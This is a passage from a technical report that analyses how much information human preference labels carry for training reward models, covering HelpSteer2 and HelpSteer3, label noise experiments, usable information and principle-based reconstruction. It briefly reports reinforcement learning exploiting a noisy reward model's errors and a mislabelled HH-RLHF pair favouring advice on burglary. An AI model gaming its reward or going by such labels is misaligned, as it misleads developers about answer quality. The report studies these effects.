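If annotators use the scale alike, quadratic-weighted kappa is close to the reliability of a single judgement, and the formula for noisy ratings then gives

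−½ log₂(1 − 0.489) = 0.48 bits

for one raw preference, or less than a fifth of the 2.6-bit ceiling (own calculation). The direction of the preference alone would convey about 0.27 bits under the same assumptions, so the strength adds about 0.21. This is the part that a developer throws away by reducing graded answers to a winner and a loser.

The half-bit figure is approximate because the formula assumes a continuous scale, while annotators had six options with none in the middle. Differing tastes and shared habits among annotators also distort it, as they did the estimate for OpenAI's labellers. That estimate, 0.36 bits per comparison, covered only which answer was better, not by how much, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

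By the same method, the average of three raw preferences has a reliability of 0.74 and carries about one bit. If errors in the two formats were independent, even error-free ratings could not have a correlation above 0.86 with this average (own calculations). Shared errors, the filtering of the data, or both must therefore have contributed to the reported correlation of 0.90.

### What the filters remove

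Nvidia's researchers raised the kappa of the preferences from 0.489 to 0.878 by removing data. They first kept the three closest preferences for each pair and dropped the pairs where those three still differed by more than two points, about 10 per cent of the total. This brought kappa to 0.843. They then dropped the 22 per cent of the remaining pairs whose average preference rounded to zero.

These filters select for agreement, so a high kappa is expected afterwards. If three annotators ignored the answers and chose among the six preferences by rolling a die, the same filters would discard three quarters of their pairs, and the rest would have a kappa between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on whether the move from −1 to 1 counts as one step or two (own calculation). Nvidia's final figure is therefore poor evidence that the labels are right. It is more reassuring that the filters removed only about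 30 per cent of the real pairs, although pairs with four or five annotators pass more easily than those with three.

The pairs whose average preference rounded to zero are still informative. No annotator could choose 0, and the three preferences lay within two points of one another, so the average can round to zero only if all three annotators chose "slightly better" and one disagreed with the other two about which answer was better. Such a pair carries the same kind of evidence as the ties that OpenAI dropped from InstructGPT's data.

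The rule of keeping the three closest judgements also hides minority views. If five annotators answer 3, 3, 2, −3 and −3, the recorded preference is 3, "much better", although two of the five thought the other answer much better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) used the individual HelpSteer2 ratings and found that annotators favoured different answers on 24 per cent of pairs, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The filtered label doesn't show which of these disagreements were errors and which were matters of taste.

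Filtering helped the reward model on Nvidia's test. The best model before a final adjustment scored 93.7. The score fell to 92.7 when the researchers kept pairs with widely spread annotations, and to 92.3 when they also used every annotation instead of the closest three. But each question in the test has one answer marked as better, so a model gets no credit for learning where people differ.

### Three ways to use the strength of a preference

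Wang and colleagues trained the model on the ratings by minimizing the squared difference between its scores and the average rating. For the preferences, they compared three loss functions. Let Δ be the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other one, and m the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3.

- Plain: −log σ(Δ)
- Margin: −log σ(Δ − m)
- Scaled: −m log σ(Δ)

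The plain loss is the Bradley-Terry loss and ignores the strength. The margin loss, which Meta used for its Llama 2 models, treats the preferred answer as if its score were m points lower, so the model has to widen the gap further. Nvidia's own scaled loss counts a pair with strength 3 as if it occurred three times in the data. The table shows the losses in four cases.

| Model's gap Δ | Annotators' strength m | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
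|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss is 2.13 in both the second and third rows, even though the model favours the right answer in the second and the wrong one in the third. The margin loss also sets a fixed score gap for each step in preference strength. In the Bradley-Terry model, gaps of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to odds of 2.7, 7.4 and 20 to one, and the annotators' instructions give no basis for those values. The margin loss pushes the two scores apart only 1.3 times as hard for a strong preference as for a slight one when training starts and the scores are equal, whereas the scaled loss pushes three times as hard (own calculation).

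The scaled loss gives the least weight to the labels that are most often wrong. The guidelines reserved "slightly better" for pairs that did not differ in correctness or in following instructions, where the choice depended on clarity, format or taste. "Much better" covered cases such as a correct answer paired with an incorrect one.

### What one or two points can show

The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks, each with a request, a better answer and a worse one. The reward model passes a task if it gives the better answer the higher score. The overall score is the average pass rate over four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. All the models in the table started from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

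| Training data and loss | RewardBench, overall |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| All five ratings | 92.4 |
| Preferences, plain loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then ratings converted into pairs, scaled loss | 92.9 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences, scaled loss | 93.7 |
| The same, extrapolated | 94.1 |

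The extrapolation in the last row used no new labels. The researchers extended the change in the model's parameters from the ratings stage to the preference stage by about half. They chose the distance by trying more than twenty values.

With this many tasks, the choice of questions gives each score a standard error of about half a point (own calculation). The standard error of the gap between two models would be about 0.7 points if they made their mistakes independently, but it is probably smaller because they answered the same questions and started from the same language model. The 0.3-point gap between ratings and strength-weighted preferences could therefore easily be chance, while the 1.5-point gap between ratings and plain preferences probably isn't due only to the choice of questions.

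Training adds uncertainty too. For each row, the researchers tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of the model on RewardBench itself and reported the best score, which favours whichever method had luckier runs. The paper doesn't report repeated runs with the same settings, but one check gives a sense of how large the uncertainty is. After publication, the team learned that 42 of their prompts might overlap with RewardBench. When they removed these prompts, less than half a per cent of the data, the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. Whether it came from leaked questions or variation between runs, this drop is as large as the gain from extrapolation.

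Most of the ratings model's 1.5-point average lead over the plain preference model came from safety, where it was ahead by 4.1 points. Averaged over the other three categories, its lead was 0.5 points (own calculation). But Nvidia had excluded unsafe requests and answers from the dataset, so neither format directly taught the model when to refuse.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded, including the strength of their preferences. The results support this to the extent that they show no clear winner. The claim that the two formats complement each other is based on a smaller gap, since real preferences scored only 0.8 points higher than ratings converted into pairs. Training order also mattered. A model trained on preferences and then ratings scored only 92.2, probably because its outputs started far outside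 the ratings' 0 to 4 range.

Training a language model to write answers, using direct preference optimisation on the same data, gives better evidence. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the model scored 38.1 before this training. Training on the preferences raised the score to 40.4, while training on the converted ratings lowered it to 32.6, with standard errors of about 1.5 points. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the score fell from 55.7 to 52.8 after training on the preferences and to 47.7 after training on the converted ratings. The stated preferences evidently contain information that subtracting one rating from another does not recover. The conversion also loses the pairs with equal ratings, which are about 27 per cent of all pairs.

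### Why the written reasons did not help

Each annotator's written reason averaged 483 characters, or about four sentences. Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a reason of that length carries several hundred bits, compared with at most 2.6 bits for the preference. The researchers trained a model to read both answers, write a reason as an annotator would, and end with a verdict. The model scored 88.1 on RewardBench, below every model in the table.

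Much of that shortfall remains without the written reasons. The same kind of model scored 90.0 when trained to name the better answer without giving a reason, compared with 91.5 for the plain preference model. Wang and colleagues suspect that choosing between two answers in one step is harder than scoring each one separately. The fair comparison for the effect of the reasons is therefore 88.1 against 90.0, a drop of about two points.

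Most of the bits in a written reason concern the writer's wording, which is irrelevant to the test. Training rewarded the model for predicting every word of the reason, so the verdict was only a small part of what it learned to predict. The reasons were also uneven: only about half contained the word "because", and the researchers left out the 7.6 per cent that included no verdict. About 6,600 pairs may have been too few for the model to learn how reasons lead to verdicts. Using up to three reasons per pair instead of one raised the score from 86.1 to 88.1. Nearly all of the gain was in hard chat (from 71.7 to 82.2), the category closest to the training data.

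The model could also find the differences between the answers without the reasons, since it had both answers as input and the reasons mostly repeated what was visible in them. It still had to learn which differences mattered to the annotators, and the verdicts may have been enough for that.

### Written feedback since 2025

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team at Nvidia, extends the design to 40,476 pairs of answers, more than four times as many as before. The pairs cover general requests, science, programming and 13 natural languages. Annotators with relevant degrees, work experience or language skills judged the specialist subsets. The six strengths, the three closest preferences and the scaled loss are unchanged. The final kappa was 0.890, which is subject to the same doubts as before.

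In the larger dataset, the strength of preferences also varied between groups of annotators. Annotators from Scale AI most often chose "better", while those from Translated, the company that handled the multilingual requests, mostly chose ties and slight preferences. The requests may have differed in difficulty, but the researchers also suspect that each company trained its annotators to use the scale differently. Graded comparisons therefore have the same problem of uneven scales as ratings, and the scaled loss gives more weight to the company whose annotators report stronger preferences.

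By 2025 Nvidia had also stopped using RewardBench. The leading models scored above 95 per cent, and in some of its mathematics tasks the better and worse answers formatted the result differently, so a model could pick the better answer without checking the mathematics. The newer tests are RM-Bench, where the worse answer may differ from the better one by a single word, and JudgeBench, which tests whether models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

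Written feedback did improve results in three later projects, which each used the text differently from the 2024 experiment. In the first, *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to write two to ten sentences of feedback on each answer, and had other annotators revise the answers accordingly. They then trained one model to write such feedback and another to revise answers using it. Adding both to a strong 70-billion-parameter model raised its Arena Hard score from 85.0 to 87.0, a gain within the margin of error. Adding them to a weaker model raised its score from 62.4 to 74.8.

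These gains come from feedback and revision together. To separate them, the team trained a version of the revising model that saw no feedback. It scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, compared with 86.4 with feedback, but on the easier requests of AlpacaEval it scored higher, 67.4 compared with 64.4. Feedback seems to help when it identifies a specific fault in a difficult answer, while on simple requests a model can find the improvements on its own.

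*HelpSteer3-Preference* tested reward models that write a critique before giving a score. One trained on all the pairs scored 82.7 on RM-Bench and 75.1 on JudgeBench, compared with 78.5 and 68.9 for a conventional reward model trained on the same data. The model learned by trial and error to write critiques that led to the right verdict, without using any human-written reasons. This approach failed with the starting model used for the conventional version and worked only with one already trained to reason at length, so the two sets of scores reflect different starting models as well as different methods. Each judgement also took more than a hundred times as much computation as the conventional model's.

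The clearest case for human-written text is *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to extract principles from the HelpSteer3 feedback, each with a verdict, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". A reward model was then trained to predict the verdict from the request, the answer and the principle. Each yes-or-no label can carry at most one bit, less than a graded preference, but the reward model is also given the principle it refers to.

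This model scored 83.6 on RM-Bench and 76.3 on JudgeBench, against 78.5 and 68.9 for the preference model. The lead depends partly on the researchers giving the model a suitable principle for each category of the test. When they always used "accuracy of information" instead, it scored 81.9 and 70.9. The lead is also smaller against other models trained on the HelpSteer3 preferences. Training on the multilingual pairs alone gave 82.4 on RM-Bench, and training on the English pairs alone gave 73.7 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench has a few hundred tasks, so a gap of two or three points there is within about one standard error (own calculation).

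The extraction yielded 1.2 million principles, but the team kept one for training only if every other annotator of the same answer had mentioned something similar. About 100,000 remained, or 33,000 after merging duplicates. A looser rule that kept almost three times as many produced a worse model. People who read the same answer often comment on different things, and it is hard for a model to distinguish a useful observation made by only one person from a mistake.

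### Counting the label bits

The preference training set for HelpSteer2 held 6,766 pairs at no more than 2.6 bits each, or under 18,000 bits in total. If three raw judgements together convey about one bit, as estimated above, the annotators' answers conveyed closer to 7,000 bits, though this is rough because the filters kept the pairs on which people agreed. The helpfulness ratings could carry up to about 47,000 bits, since the training set had about 20,300 rated answers at up to 2.3 bits each (own calculations).

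These labels were used to train a model with 70 billion parameters, about four million for every bit the preferences could have carried. Before this training, the model already picked the better answer in 84 per cent of RewardBench tasks when asked to judge. Training on the combined labels raised this to 93.7 per cent. The language model already had most of what a reward model needs to recognise a good answer, and it learned from the labels how the annotators weighed one quality against another.

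More labels did not always produce a better model, either. On RM-Bench, the model trained on the whole of HelpSteer3-Preference scored 78.5, almost four points below the one trained only on its multilingual fifth. The model trained on the whole dataset was also more easily swayed by length. Its success rate fell from 85 to 60 per cent when the wrong answer was long and the right one short, while the multilingual model's fell only from 85 to 78. The additional pairs increased the maximum number of label bits, but some of what the model learned from them was a preference for longer answers.

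## Four public preference datasets: what their labels convey to a reward model

Nvidia's data were not unusual in offering more label bits than a reward model could turn into accuracy. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, looked for the same gap in four public datasets of pairwise comparisons:

- HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, where people judged about 160,000 pairs of answers by language models of one family
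- UltraFeedback, where various language models wrote the answers and scores from GPT-4 decided which was better
- LMSYS Arena preferences, about 55,000 votes by users of the Chatbot Arena website on answers to their own questions
- PKU-SafeRLHF, about 30,000 comparisons collected to make models safer

They trained reward models starting from OPT (350 million parameters), TinyLlama (about 1 billion), and the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 (7 billion). For each dataset, they measured how much adding examples improved the models, how well training withstood wrong labels, and how similar the paired answers were. They tested the models on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and on RewardBench, the benchmark that Nvidia used for HelpSteer2.

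### When more labels add little

On held-out comparisons, the larger models gained less than the smaller ones from each doubling of the training data. The gain was highest on PKU-SafeRLHF, at 2.4 to 4.7 per cent per doubling depending on the model. Shen and colleagues also calculated how much of each dataset a model needed to reach 95 per cent of its full-data accuracy. It needed 10 to 25 per cent of the comparisons in HH-RLHF and at least half of those in PKU-SafeRLHF. Most of HH-RLHF is therefore redundant for these models, because the later labels mostly repeat preferences that the earlier ones had already shown, just as the sixth pair from a ranking of four may only confirm the first five.

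The 95 per cent threshold is more lenient than it sounds, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), a model with 3 billion parameters trained on HH-RLHF agreed with 68 per cent of the held-out labels. Ninety-five per cent of that is 64.6 per cent, which keeps only about four fifths of the model's 18-point lead over guessing (own calculation).

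More data often didn't improve performance on RewardBench and sometimes reduced it. At every sample size, UltraFeedback led in chat, HH-RLHF in reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF in safety. Ten thousand examples from PKU-SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues don't say in which category, but it was probably safety, since HH-RLHF always led in reasoning.

The larger sample could have carried fourteen times as many bits, but the benchmark tested only some of what those bits were about. HH-RLHF includes comparisons about harmful requests, so relevance may not be the whole explanation. Some of its labels also favour the worse answer. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for help stealing a neighbour's jewellery. The answer labelled better explains how to break in, and the one labelled worse declines to advise.

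Shen and colleagues also tried to identify informative comparisons in advance. They used a small language model to convert each answer into a vector, then measured the similarity of the two vectors in each pair. HH-RLHF had many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback. They called a pair "high information" if its similarity was below 0.8, and trained models on these pairs and on random samples of the same size. The high-information pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to the larger ones.

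The similarity of two responses' wording is a weak guide to how much information a comparison between them carries. Two letters to a landlord may differ only in a sentence that threatens legal action, and the tenant's choice between them would clearly show what she thinks of threats. Two answers may also differ so much that anyone could predict which one will be preferred, and then the label adds almost no information. How predictable a label is depends on what the model already knows, which Shen and colleagues suggest is one reason the larger models did not benefit.

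### Flipping three labels in ten

To test robustness, Shen and colleagues swapped the better and worse answers in a random share of the training pairs. The table shows each model's accuracy on held-out comparisons after training with 30 per cent of the pairs swapped, as a percentage of its best accuracy.

| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 92.6 |
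| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 84.9 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 90.7 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that all four datasets are fairly robust. They report that performance held up until they had flipped 30 to 40 per cent of the labels, and that RewardBench scores followed the same pattern.

The lowest figure in the table, 79 per cent for the base version of Llama 2, is much worse than it looks. If the best accuracy on HH-RLHF was 68 per cent, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, random guessing would reach 74 per cent of that. Llama 2 would then be right on about 54 per cent of pairs and would have lost four fifths of its lead over guessing. TinyLlama, at 90 per cent, would have kept a little over 60 per cent of its lead (own calculations).

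The models' confidence changed more consistently than their accuracy. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a reward model's scores for two answers into a probability that the better one wins. As the share of flipped labels grew, these probabilities moved towards one half for every model and dataset. They moved fastest for models trained on HH-RLHF and LMSYS, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that HH-RLHF may have been noisier to begin with.

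### Why accuracy survives the loss of information

An error rate of 30 per cent lowers the most a label can convey from 1 bit to 0.12 bits, by the formula for noisy comparisons. It seems odd that a model could lose nearly nine tenths of the information in each label and still choose the right answer almost as often as it would without the errors.

If a thousand tenants each compare two letters and all prefer the shorter one, a learner who knows that length decides, but not in which direction, has one bit to learn. If 30 per cent of the labels are then flipped, about 700 will still favour the shorter letter and 300 the longer one. This is nearly fourteen standard errors from an even split, so the learner can be practically certain of the rule and, once it has the rule, predict every new comparison correctly. Even 31 such labels would give the right majority about 99 per cent of the time (own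 calculations). The thousand clean labels contained a thousand bits of answers but only one bit about the tenants' taste, which every label repeated, so the flips removed only redundant information about it.

The number of labels matters again when there are more preferences to learn. For answers of nearly equal quality, flipping a share p of the labels multiplies the Fisher information in each one by (1 − 2p)², which is 0.16 when 30 per cent are flipped. A dataset of 140,000 labels with 30 per cent flipped therefore carries about as much information as 22,000 of the original labels (own calculation). That is 16 per cent of the dataset, which is within the 10 to 25 per cent of HH-RLHF that was enough to reach 95 per cent of full accuracy.

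The way accuracy is counted also hides part of the loss, because it only registers which answer scores higher. If people prefer answer A to answer B with probability t, the flipped labels favour A with probability

p + (1 − 2p)t

When 30 per cent of labels are flipped (p = 0.3), a 90 per cent preference becomes 66 per cent and a 60 per cent preference becomes 54 per cent. Every preference moves towards one half, but none crosses it as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped. A model that fits the flipped labels well will therefore rank every pair as before, with smaller gaps between the scores. The gap for the 90 per cent preference falls from 2.2 to 0.7 (own calculations). Shen and colleagues also explain their results as growing uncertainty without reversed predictions.

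They also found that noise improved calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. On RewardBench, the calibration error of a model trained on UltraFeedback fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when they flipped 30 per cent of the labels. This doesn't show that the model had learned more because, as they point out, a model that gives the average of the labels for every pair has no calibration error but conveys no information.

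Redundancy and the choice of measure don't explain everything in the table. HH-RLHF needed a much smaller share of its labels than PKU-SafeRLHF, so redundancy alone would make it more robust, yet flipping labels did it more harm in three of the four models. A large model can also memorise wrong labels one by one instead of averaging over them, as OpenAI's reward model did with repeated texts. This may be why the base version of Llama 2 did so badly. The chat version lost far less. Meta had already trained it partly on HH-RLHF, so it may have already learned some of what the flipped labels no longer conveyed.

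### Where noise does more harm

Zhang and colleagues repeated the flipping experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and one more dataset, Skywork-Reward, which has 80,000 carefully selected pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs that ordinary reward models judged correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | 68.1 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
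| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 72.6 | 67.3 | 62.6 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8 | 70.2 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 |

Skywork-Reward produced by far the best model from clean labels, but its score fell by 14 points when 20 per cent of the labels were flipped, while HH-RLHF's fell by less than one point on the same benchmark. This is evidence against Shen and colleagues' suggestion that better datasets tolerate more noise. Flipped labels do less harm when a dataset conveys little beyond broad preferences than when it conveys finer distinctions, which take more correct labels to learn.

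Accuracy also understates the harm to a language model that trains on the reward model's scores. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on clean labels and another on labels with 30 per cent flipped, then used each for reinforcement learning, with a separate reward model standing in for the human judge. The language model trained with the clean reward model had a win rate of 74.3 per cent, compared with 48.7 per cent for the one trained with the noisy reward model. The latter's quality also declined late in training as it drifted further from its starting point. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can miss this harm because reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, including outputs that score highly by mistake.

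Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured this harm at many noise levels. They trained a model with 770 million parameters by direct preference optimisation on summaries and dialogue. They treated a much larger reward model's preferences as correct, so they could set the error rate exactly. Up to 30 per cent noise, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate against the untrained model by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, each extra 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30.

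Information per label follows the opposite pattern, falling by 0.47 bits as noise rises from zero to 10 per cent but by only 0.03 bits as it rises from 40 to 50 per cent. Redundancy in the dataset explains the difference. The number of labels needed for a given precision grows with 1/(1 − 2p)², so compared with noise-free labels it takes 1.6 times as many at 10 per cent noise, 6 times at 30, 25 times at 40 and 100 times at 45 (own calculations). A dataset with many more labels than it needs can absorb the first increases, but not the last. Even at 45 per cent noise, the trained model won more than half of its comparisons, while with purely random labels it won fewer than half.

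Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error: random flips, errors that become more likely the closer the two answers are, and errors from a reward model that misjudges the answers. At the same error rate, the three did similar harm. But none of them has a consistent direction, so they cancel out when there are many labels. If annotators systematically choose the longer answer without reading it, their errors add up, and the model learns them as a preference. Held-out labels from the same annotators contain the same errors, so a test on those labels would score the mistake as correct.

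Redundancy can even help a learner find wrong labels, because the other labels show what a given label should have been. Zhang and colleagues train two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model picks the pairs whose labels it finds least surprising, and the other model trains on those. When the researchers flipped 40 per cent of the labels, flipped labels made up 83 per cent of the most surprising two fifths. Discarding those two fifths would leave 11 per cent of the remaining labels flipped (own calculation). The method draws on the other labels and on what the models knew before. With 40 per cent of HH-RLHF's labels flipped, it raised the RewardBench score from 64.4 to 74.4. However, a surprising label may be a correct but unusual preference, a risk that Nvidia's filters also ran with HelpSteer2.

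### How noisy are the public datasets?

All these experiments add errors to labels that already contain some. Zhang and colleagues list noise rates of 15 to 41.9 per cent for open datasets, which would leave between 0.39 and 0.02 bits per label. They took the rates from a table by Gao and colleagues, which shows that most of them are not error rates of human labellers.

Only one row in that table concerns people. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models, 19 to 37 per cent of crowd workers' preferences disagreed with a reference such as expert judgements, which corresponds to 0.30 to 0.05 bits per label. The other rows give the rates at which AI judges or reward models disagreed with the reference labels. These were 15 to 34 per cent for AI judges on MT-Bench, 21 to 27 per cent for reward models on summaries of Reddit posts, and 34.8 per cent for a reward model on WebGPT, a dataset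 of answers to factual questions. The 2025 list seems to contain a copying error. It gives 35.5 to 41.9 per cent for Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit, where the original has 26.3. The higher range matches the original's figures for Meta's own data on helpfulness and safety.

A reward model's disagreement with the labels combines its own mistakes with those of the labellers. If a share a of the labels is wrong, and the model is wrong on a share b of pairs independently of the labels, they disagree on

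a + b − 2ab

of the pairs. A disagreement rate of 27 per cent from a model that is itself wrong 15 per cent of the time implies that 17 per cent of the labels are wrong. Each label would then convey about 0.34 bits, instead of the 0.16 that follows from reading the 27 per cent as label noise (own calculations). By the same reasoning, OpenAI's labellers disagreed with each other more often than they erred. If the model and the labellers share a bias, the independence assumption fails, and disagreement can understate the noise.

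### What a given model can extract

None of these figures shows how many bits a particular model gets out of a dataset. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimate a quantity of this kind. They start from an objection to Shannon's measure. If somebody encrypts a text, the mutual information between the text and its label stays the same, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A real model would learn nothing from it. Usable information, a concept from earlier work by Xu and colleagues, counts only what a given family of models, V, can extract:

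I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here X is the text and Y its label. H_V(Y) is the average surprise, log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the best model in the family gives the correct label without seeing the text. H_V(Y | X) is the same average for the best model that does see the text. To estimate both, the researchers fine-tune one model on texts with labels and another on labels with an empty text, then compare their average surprise on held-out examples. Decrypting a text can raise its usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not apply to this measure.

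They tested it on classification tasks. In a dataset where each text is hate speech, offensive or neither, the language model BERT could extract an average of 0.724 bits of information about the label from each text. It could still extract 0.490 bits when everything except 50 potentially offensive words was deleted. In SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, BERT extracted about 1.2 of a possible 1.6 bits, and about 1.1 when the words were in random order (averages over the three classes, calculated for this report). A model can evidently predict such labels well without understanding much.

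Usable information drops before accuracy does. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten passes over the data, the models became less certain of the correct labels long before they began to choose wrong ones. By the end, every model's usable information on the test set was at its lowest, while accuracy had declined only slightly from its peak.

The method carries over to comparisons in principle. If the two answers appear in random order, the label has an entropy of one bit, and the usable information is one bit minus the reward model's average surprise. A model that predicts every label correctly extracts 0.99 bits per label if it gives each a probability of 0.99, but only 0.49 bits if it gives each a probability of 0.7, the most that labels with 30 per cent flips would support. Accuracy alone gives a minimum, so the model that agreed with 68 per cent of HH-RLHF's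 labels extracted at least 0.10 bits per label (own calculations).

Usable information measures how well the texts predict the labels, not how much the model learns from the labels. If a language model could already predict every label before training, the usable information would be the full bit, but the labels would add nothing. Ethayarajh and colleagues treat high usable information as a sign that a dataset is easy. A developer who wants new information needs labels that the model can't yet predict but could learn to.

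### Compressing preferences into principles

If a dataset mostly repeats a few preferences, a short list of them should reproduce most of its labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tests this. A language model proposes principles that could explain each comparison, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and has the model apply those it kept to the training pairs. It discards principles that contradict the original labels more often than they match them, or that apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs. A language model then uses the remaining list, called a constitution, to judge held-out pairs. The more of the original labels it reproduces, the better the list summarises the data.

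AlpacaEval has 648 comparisons, each with four human judgements. GPT-4o did about as well on them without a constitution as with one, since it already shared most of the annotators' preferences. Reversing every label made the test harder. GPT-4o alone then agreed with 27 per cent of the held-out labels, and with a constitution derived from 65 comparisons it agreed with 66 per cent. With 324 comparisons for training and 324 for testing, a constitution raised agreement from 34 to 61 per cent.

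These gains are smaller in bits than they appear. A judge who is wrong 73 per cent of the time is as informative as one who is right 73 per cent of the time, if the learner knows to reverse the answers. The constitution had to convey only one bit, "do the opposite", but accuracy with it was still lower than reversing the judge's answers would have given (66 against 73 per cent in the small test, 61 against 66 in the large one; own calculations).

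Single principles explain little about the labels. On Chatbot Arena, a principle favouring overly long answers applied to 97 per cent of comparisons and matched the label in 57 per cent of those, or 0.014 bits per comparison. A principle favouring numbered lists applied to 46 per cent of comparisons and matched the label in 62 per cent of those, or 0.020 bits per comparison (own calculations). The 57 per cent could mean that everybody leans slightly towards long answers, or that 57 per cent of people always prefer them and the others never do.

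There is some evidence for such differences between people. Findeis and colleagues compared two groups of participants in PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people around the world. The constitutions for one group favoured concise answers, those for the other often favoured more detail, and neither group's constitution worked well for the other. When labels from such groups are pooled, they partly cancel out, as flipped labels do, although nobody made a mistake. However, these constitutions came from only 30 and 80 comparisons, and the researchers tested them on the same comparisons, so some of the fit may be chance. They also stress that different constitutions can explain the same labels equally well, and that a principle can fit the labels without being the annotators' reason for choosing them.

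An estimate from June 2026 covers more models. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena with six language models, using up to 30 principles at a time. A language model given the principles reproduced 64.5 per cent of the held-out labels on average. A refined version, which tests each principle early and rewrites weak ones using counterexamples, raised this to 65.5 per cent. These figures correspond to 0.06 to 0.07 bits per label (own calculation).

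Some of that accuracy comes from the language model that applies the principles. Clifford and colleagues also predicted labels by counting one vote per principle, so the model could not fill in missing criteria or weigh one principle against another. With the original principles, vote counting reproduced 60.7 per cent of the held-out labels and agreed with the language model on only 73 per cent of pairs. With the refined principles, it reproduced 64.6 per cent and agreed with the language model on 78 per cent. On the training labels, vote counting had scored about 70 per cent with either set. The original principles lost about nine points on new comparisons, which suggests that part of what they had captured was specific to the training pairs.

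The principles are also open to interpretation. When two different language models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured in 72 per cent of cases. When one model judged the same pair twice, its answers matched in only 80.5 per cent of cases. If its errors are independent, about one vote in nine differs from the model's usual reading (own calculation). A reconstruction rate of 65 per cent is therefore a minimum for how predictable the labels are. The remaining 35 per cent combines noise in the human labels, differences in taste, preferences missing from the list of principles, and mistakes by the model applying it, and this method can't separate them.

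## Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment: choosing which comparisons to ask for

Many labels in a fixed dataset repeat information from earlier labels. A learner that chooses its own questions can try to skip those whose answers would add little information, but it has to estimate how much each answer would add before seeing it.

The standard estimate is the expected information gain. This is the mutual information between the coming answer and the judge's reward function, meaning the rule by which she values one option above another. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use it to choose comparisons between clips of simulated robots. For any question it equals

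H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward function)

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the reward function were known, averaged over the reward functions that are still plausible. This part comes from the judge's inconsistency, so learning more about her taste does not reduce it.

### Why a close call can teach nothing

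Suppose the learner has narrowed the tenant's taste down to four equally plausible reward functions. Two score short letters higher and two score long ones higher. All four score polite letters above rude ones, though one does so by a smaller margin. The table shows three questions the learner could ask (own calculations, in bits).

| Drafts to compare | Chance that the first wins, under each reward function | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy if the reward function were known | Expected gain |
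|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, rude | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Short, long | 0.90, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Two near copies | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The learner already assigns a 96 per cent probability to the tenant preferring the polite letter, so asking her would almost certainly change nothing. The question about length divides the reward functions evenly. If she picks the short letter, the probability of each of the two that favour short letters rises from 25 to 45 per cent, and that of each of the other two falls to 5 per cent. Asking her the same question again, with independent errors, would then provide only 0.21 bits, because her answer is now more predictable.

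Her pick between the near copies is as hard to predict as her pick between the letters of different length, but it is equally likely under all four reward functions, so it doesn't change their probabilities. Researchers use the term "epistemic" for uncertainty that data about her taste can remove, to separate it from the randomness in her answers.

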